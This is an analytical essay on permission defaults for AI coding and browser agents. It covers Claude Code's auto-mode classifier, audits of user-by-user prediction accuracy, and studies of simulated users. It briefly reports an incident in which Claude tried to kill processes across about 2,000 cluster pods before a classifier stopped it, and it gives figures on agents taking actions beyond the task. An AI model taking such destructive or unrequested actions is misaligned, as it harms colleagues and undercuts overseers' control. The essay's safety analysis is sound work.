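Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes Claude Code's original default, which was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, as "purposefully conservative". From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following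 week.

According to Anthropic, by late November interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Sessions in those organisations still start in a mode that asks for approval.

Anthropic tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". Users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that the average user was not reviewing prompts closely. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Prompting by default no longer protected many of these users, so their realistic alternative to auto mode was little or no review.

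Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It caught 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

This is much better than the average tester, but not necessarily better than a careful one. Suppose 90 of 100 users each catch 5% of dangerous commands and the other ten each catch 95%. The average is 14%, close to the result in the experiment. Moving everyone to a classifier that catches 89% would greatly help the 90, but the careful ten would go from missing 5% of dangerous commands to missing 11%.

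The experiment can't show whether such a group exists, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Every tester may have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of catching it, or one tester in seven may have been someone who would catch every such command. The decline in refusals during long sessions suggests that each person's attention also varies. The closest thing to evidence about careful reviewers is in the top row of the table, where the classifier allowed six of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 4%. If those testers always paid attention, replacing their review with the classifier would make them slightly less safe.

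A careful user would do better with both checks, even though adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. If a careful user misses 5% of dangerous commands, the classifier misses 11%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 0.6%. A builder could offer both checks as an optional setting and spare everyone else the prompts.

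The test also used clearly dangerous commands. It shows that auto mode is good at stopping actions almost nobody wants, but not how well it handles actions users disagree about, such as an unrequested edit to a configuration file.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

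Users had chosen their own mode, so people in auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so comparing the modes overall requires knowing how often each is flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the safety systems flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, flagged sessions would contain 6.3 cases of harm per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto-mode sessions, reversing the comparison.

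### The rules that auto mode sets aside

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allowed any shell command and another 43% that allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can also delete files or send data.

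When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops several kinds of permission, according to Anthropic:

- rules that allow every shell command
- rules that allow an interpreter with any input
- rules that allow a package manager to run scripts
- rules that let Claude start other agents or run monitoring commands without review

In auto mode, a narrow rule, such as permission to run one particular test command, stays in force. So do rules that block an action or require a prompt. Claude Code restores the dropped rules when the user leaves auto mode.

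This formally overrides what users have said they want, but someone who clicked "allow Python" in the middle of a task probably wanted to stop the prompts, not to authorise anything a script might do. The users with a real complaint are those who understood the rule and meant it, for instance because they work in a disposable container. They have to leave auto mode to get their rule back.

Users can also adjust the default by telling Claude what they want. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. Approvals have to be more specific, so "You can force-push" doesn't clear a block unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Askell and colleagues similarly advise more caution about instructions that loosen a model's behaviour than about those that tighten it. But a restriction stated in conversation can be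 lost if Claude Code compresses a long conversation and drops the message, so users who need a guarantee are better off writing a rule.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which won't suit a user who welcomes the classifier but still wants to choose between two designs.

### Where a user's preferences do not decide

Some actions mostly affect people other than the user. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of a shared computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. A classifier stopped it. A user with a high tolerance for risk can't accept that loss on behalf of colleagues whose work would disappear. Askell and colleagues compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety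 codes that protect others. When an agent decides whether to act or ask, it must count harm to other people separately and not discount it because the user tolerates risk.

An employer may have its own rules. Administrators can stop everyone in an organisation from using auto mode or the mode that bypasses prompts, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how they can restrict the websites its browser agent visits. Under the constitution, a business that builds on Claude can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the business's limits. The business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. A builder should store an employer's rules separately from an employee's predicted preferences, so that the agent can drop a rule when the employer does.

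Some products forbid certain actions whatever the user chooses. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files in any permission mode. This protects the budget traveller from unwanted purchases, but the business traveller loses out because they can't have it buy a lounge pass even if they ask.

Anthropic is less strict in Claude Code. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder during a terminal session in auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user and refuses the command if there is no answer within two minutes. A user can turn off that prompt in bypass mode, but only with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously". The two products serve different people, and a developer working in a throwaway container may have a good reason to allow something that hardly any browser user would want.

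The hardest cases involve users who accept a risk to themselves without understanding it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice concern but respect people's right to make dangerous choices about their own lives. That is a good rule when the user knows the danger, but accepting a risk means little if the user doesn't understand it. Carroll and colleagues' finding about financial illiteracy suggests that a protective default will serve such users better than forcing them to choose.

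A builder can't easily test every user's understanding, but can require users to name what an action puts at risk when they approve it. Someone who types "force-push to the release branch" has probably thought about that branch, which may not be true of someone who clicks "allow all". Experts will find naming each risk tedious, so an agent could let them approve a whole category of actions after they have approved a few specific ones in it.

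### One standard or the user's choice

One argument for a uniform standard is that it makes agents predictable. OpenAI argues that published defaults let people anticipate what a model will do without writing their own instructions, and help them tell whether a behavior is intended or a bug. If an agent pushes code for one engineer but asks another first, their team can't easily plan around it. The reply is that a user can predict an agent that follows their own rules better than one that follows an average. OpenAI lets a model adjust defaults such as tone from context, but requires an explicit instruction to change defaults such as truthfulness, so that they don't drift unnoticed. Predictability is therefore a good reason not to guess that a user would welcome more initiative, but a weak reason to keep the user from asking for it.

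A uniform standard also makes it easier to hold someone accountable. After an incident, investigators can check whether the agent broke a published rule or the rule itself was bad. With personal settings, a developer can blame the user for having approved something similar months ago. Logging which rule authorised each action and who set it can solve much of this problem. It helps less when the agent acted on a prediction, because an estimated 92% chance that the user would approve doesn't identify anyone who made a decision.

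The security argument for uniformity is that every setting that loosens an agent's behaviour gives an attacker something to change. A downloaded software project could contain a settings file that turns off permission checks, so Anthropic makes Claude Code ignore that setting when it comes from a project's own files. The argument is weaker for settings that only make an agent more cautious, since they give an attacker little to exploit. Uniformity also creates a security risk, because an attacker who finds a command that gets past the shared classifier can use it against everyone.

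The reason to let users choose is that people like the three travellers who can't afford the insurance know their own bank balances, and the developer doesn't. *Deciding by Default* favours letting people choose when their situations differ in relevant ways and they prefer to decide for themselves.

The best argument against treating users' choices as considered preferences is that people often choose when they are irritated and in a hurry. Users also freely chose to start sessions with permission prompts bypassed and to set rules that allowed any Python script. A default based on those choices would give many users an agent far more permissive than they would want if they thought about it.

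That is a good reason to make the agent's limits harder to loosen than to tighten, but not to deny users the choice. It is also a good reason to offer that choice before or after a task rather than during one. For purchases, the agent could start by asking, remember a refusal made with one tap, and act alone only when the user has named the kind of purchase and a spending limit. The ask-first traveller would have nothing to set up, and the budget traveller would need one tap. The business traveller would have to write a sentence such as "insurance and lounge passes are fine, up to $40 a trip", which would take only a few seconds.

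## Testing the predictions user by user

Suppose a test finds that an agent does what its users want in 90% of decisions. The agent might be right 90% of the time for every user. Or it might be right 50% of the time for one user in ten, no better than a coin toss, and 94.4% of the time for the other nine. The average would still be about 90% (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%).

The table shows the second case for 100 users with 20 decisions each.

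| Users | Decisions | Unwanted actions | Needless questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served 10 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Other 90 | 1,800 | 20 | 80 | 94.4% |
| All 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

Ten people suffer half of the mistakes and 80% of the unwanted actions. If an unwanted action costs $25 and a needless question $2, each of the ten loses $204, while each of the others loses about $7. A builder who watched only the bottom row could also improve the agent for the wrong people, because removing every mistake among the other 90 would raise overall accuracy to 95% without helping the ten.

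Real predictors show similar gaps. Wu and colleagues built one that was right 85% of the time overall but only 70% for the fifth of users it predicted worst.

### An audit procedure

Users themselves should make the judgements in an audit, because automatic checks often disagree with them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a standard test in which an agent handles requests for a shop or airline. The test checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

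1. Draw about 20 recent decisions from each user. Sampling sessions at random would let heavy users dominate the result. Include actions the agent took, questions it asked, and actions it considered but left alone.
2. Within a day or two, describe each situation as it stood before the agent decided. Ask the user whether the agent should have gone ahead, asked first or left the matter alone, and allow "not sure" as an answer.
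3. Compare the answers with what the agent did, using the table below.
4. Record each user's experience with the agent, stated willingness to take risks, and working style, such as how often they step in.
5. For each group, report unwanted actions and needless questions separately. Show the worst-served tenth of users beside the average.
6. Repeat some of the questions later, as in the survey of how far users differ, to check how consistent the answers are.

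| What the agent did | User wanted it to go ahead | User wanted it to ask | User wanted it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | Correct | Unwanted action | Unwanted action |
| Asked | Needless question | Correct | Needless question |
| Did nothing | Missed action | Missed question | Correct |

At the end of Yan's simulated day, participants reviewed every action that had run and marked it "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." A builder could reuse that shorter question, but the answers would identify only unwanted actions.

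Unwanted actions and needless questions have to be counted separately because an agent can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, it can avoid all unwanted actions by asking every time. The worst-served tenth of users will also be different for each count. The budget traveller is likely to be in it for unwanted actions, and the business traveller for needless questions.

If every group gets similar results but the worst-served tenth of users does far worse than the average, the recorded traits do not explain who gets poor service. The builder should then read those users' decisions one by one.

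### How many decisions an audit needs

For an error rate e measured on n independent decisions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n). An error rate of 10% on 100 decisions has a margin of about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. On 1,000 decisions, the margin falls to about 2 points.

These margins are too narrow when several decisions come from the same user, because a user with one bad result is likely to have others. With m decisions per user, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from lasting differences between users. In the 100-user example, ρ is about 0.2. If 50 such users made 20 decisions each, the margin would be about 4 points instead of 2, and the 1,000 decisions would give only as much precision as one decision from each of about 210 users. Recruiting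 more users is usually better than asking each one more questions.

Breaking the results down by several traits at once also leaves few decisions in each group. Three levels each of experience, risk preference and working style make 27 combinations, with about 37 decisions in each. An error rate of 10% in one combination would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so an audit of this size should report results for one trait at a time.

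Some users land in the worst-served tenth by bad luck. The builder can correct for this by using half of each user's decisions to identify the worst-served users and the other half to measure how well the agent serves them. In the example, flagging anyone with three or more mistakes in the first ten decisions would catch about nine of the ten badly served users and wrongly flag only one or two of the other 90.

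### People do not always agree with themselves

No predictor can match every answer if users answer the same question differently on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, measured how often this happens. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries. In each pair, one answer was written with access to their personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices in which they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of those in which they had called it "slightly better".

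If people give the same answer twice in 68% of comparisons, the highest accuracy a predictor can reach is between 68% and 80%, provided that people's underlying preferences stay the same and they do not remember their first answers. The upper limit applies if each person has a usual answer to every comparison and gives it with the same probability, a. Two answers then match with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 68% when a = 0.8, so a perfect predictor would always give the usual answer and be right 80% of the time. The lower limit applies if people are certain about 36% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest. They would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right only 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time.

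The researchers' own model predicted strong preferences correctly 72.8% of the time, about as often as people repeated those preferences themselves.

The retest had only 75 comparisons, from ten people. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 68% would be uncertain by about 11 points. The retest used chat responses, and people may be more consistent about an agent spending their money than about which of two answers reads better. Even there, 17 of the 35 people who wrote rules in Yan's study later approved something they had ruled out.

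Economists have a related problem when people's choices don't match the values they state. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which mismatches noisy decisions could produce even if preferences were stable. A builder who asks for a yes or no in one audit and a dollar cost in the next should likewise expect some disagreement between the two.

A user's consistency also affects what a builder should do when the agent predicts that user's answers poorly. Suppose the agent is right about two people's answers half the time. One person gives the same answer to 95% of repeated questions, so the agent has misunderstood a stable preference and could learn it. The other gives the same answer to only 50%, so more training will not help. For that person, the agent should favour actions that are easy to undo.

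### What happens when a model plays the user

Recruiting people is expensive, so many developers test agents on simulated users, language models that play the user from a written description. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches.

The researchers first had GPT-4o play both the agent and the user five times on each task, then chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of the tasks with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 participants. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people would behave naturally.

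The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. With people in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. These averages are close, but only because large errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The gap between simulated users and people averaged 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of attempts.

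Chance explains part of this. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 60% tasks, where people did worse than their own average.

Simulated users represented some groups better than others. The table covers people aged 18 to 34, the only age group the researchers recruited in every country.

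| Group | Agent's success with people | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two American groups was larger and statistically significant. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers adjusted for education and experience with AI, but they recruited White speakers of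 the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so dialect may not fully explain the difference.

Simulated users also used polite words such as "please" and "thank you" more often (in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users) and asked questions more often (in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%). The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures in the first group and 24% in the second. Real users more often misunderstood the task or did only part of it. A builder relying on simulation would therefore put too much effort into fixing the agent's own mistakes and too little into helping it handle confused users.

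The results also depended on which model played the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues measured completed tasks rather than approval, and they used one agent from 2024, but one of their results is relevant to overreach. The agent took actions beyond those the task required in 5.6% of simulated conversations and in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group. Tests with simulated users may therefore understate how often an agent does too much.

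### Attempts to build more varied simulated users

Telling a model to act like a particular kind of person has had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated users a local name and city, the average gap shrank by 7.9 points for India but grew by 8.6 for Kenya. Asking simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they found between simulated and real customers, but it lowered the simulator's overall score for resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best of their 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

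Models trained specifically to imitate users did not close the gap either. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four such models and found that agents succeeded less often with them than with people. They attributed this to the models' trouble following instructions, which suggests that the lower success rate was not a sign of realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

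*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more elaborate method called Persona Policies. A program writes instructions for simulating varied users, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful elder, while keeping their goals the same. A language model repeatedly edits the program and keeps versions whose simulated users resemble real ones on 19 measures of how they write and respond, and also cover more of the range of behaviour found among people.

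The researchers validated the method in three ways:

- **Blind judgements.** Sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged whether the user was human. They said yes for 80.4% of the new simulated users, 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of the standard simulated users.
- **Range of behaviour.** The new users' behaviour overlapped with 79% of the real distribution, on average across the 19 measures, compared with 56% for the standard ones.
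- **Live conversations.** The researchers trained one agent partly on conversations with the new users and another only on the standard ones. In 239 chats with 36 people, unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, and task success rose from 29.5% to 36.4%.

The live test is the most relevant to a builder, but it is small. If the chats were split about evenly between the agents, the 8-point fall in unwanted actions would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 7-point rise in success a margin of about 12. The other two tests concern manner, such as how a simulated user writes. A simulated user can write like an impatient commuter and still approve purchases that a real commuter would reject.

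*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also compares whole distributions, which is better than comparing averages. If half of real users are polite in 40% of their turns and the other half never are, a simulator that makes every user polite in 20% of turns has the right average but doesn't match any real user.

A simulated user may score well on validation and still have faults that matter. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spoiled simulated users in ten ways, for example by telling them to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue a different goal. They checked whether four existing sets of validation measures gave the spoiled users lower scores. None detected more than six of the faults, and all missed favouritism towards one agent. Some combined scores were higher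 for users who accepted broken work. A builder who chose a simulator by such a score could end up with one that approves nearly everything, and the test would then record almost no unwanted actions.

The researchers' measures detected all ten faults. The measures check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, behave like real users as a group, and keep the goals, requirements and standards of the particular person they represent. This is the right kind of check for a user-by-user audit, but the same team designed both the faults and the measures. The measures were much better at detecting a fault on average than at picking out individual bad conversations. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the conversations with individual-level faults, the best measure let through only 10% of the simulated conversations without added faults. The researchers also applied the measures to six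 simulators, using 351 real sessions, and no simulator came first on all three.

A builder can still use simulated users to find crashes and compare early versions of an agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and that the builder report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For approval prediction, the people repeating the tasks should come from every group in the audit, because agreement on average could hide the same errors that *Lost in Simulation* found.

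### Signs of an averaging failure after launch

Between audits, a builder can check the agent's ordinary records for signs of the average-user problem, such as approvals that cluster by user. Suppose users approve 60% of requests to install a package, and each has answered ten. If everyone had the same 60% chance of approving, fewer than one user in 100 would approve all ten, and about one in 10,000 would refuse all ten. If instead a third of users always approve and a quarter always refuse, a single prediction of 60% is wrong for most users. The users who always refuse are stronger evidence than those who always approve, because some of the latter may be clicking out of habit.

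Complaints can also cluster among a few users. If 100 complaints were spread at random across 1,000 users, the chance that anyone made three or more would be about one in seven. Several people with that many would suggest that the agent keeps failing them, though some people complain more readily than others. The builder can check whether each person's complaints concern the same kind of action.

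Heavy use of overrides is another sign. Users override an agent when they undo its actions, interrupt it or change its settings. Someone who adds restrictions has probably seen the agent take unwanted actions, while someone who switches off prompts has probably been asked too many questions. If many users are in each group, moving the shared default will help one group and hurt the other. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret, because users who are tired or short of time, like some in *Let the Agent Do It?*, may have stopped noticing the agent's mistakes.

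Users with the worst experience may leave after a single bad action, before they complain or change a setting, and their departure makes the agent look better. Suppose the agent's accuracy is 50% for 100 of its 1,000 users and 94.4% for the rest, and each month half of the first group still using it leave. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92% after one month and 93% after two, although the agent has not changed. To check for this, a builder can compare how often users leave in the week after reversing an unrequested action with how often they leave in the week after keeping a similar one. The audit should also invite people who have recently left, and its average should still include the last results of those who don't reply.
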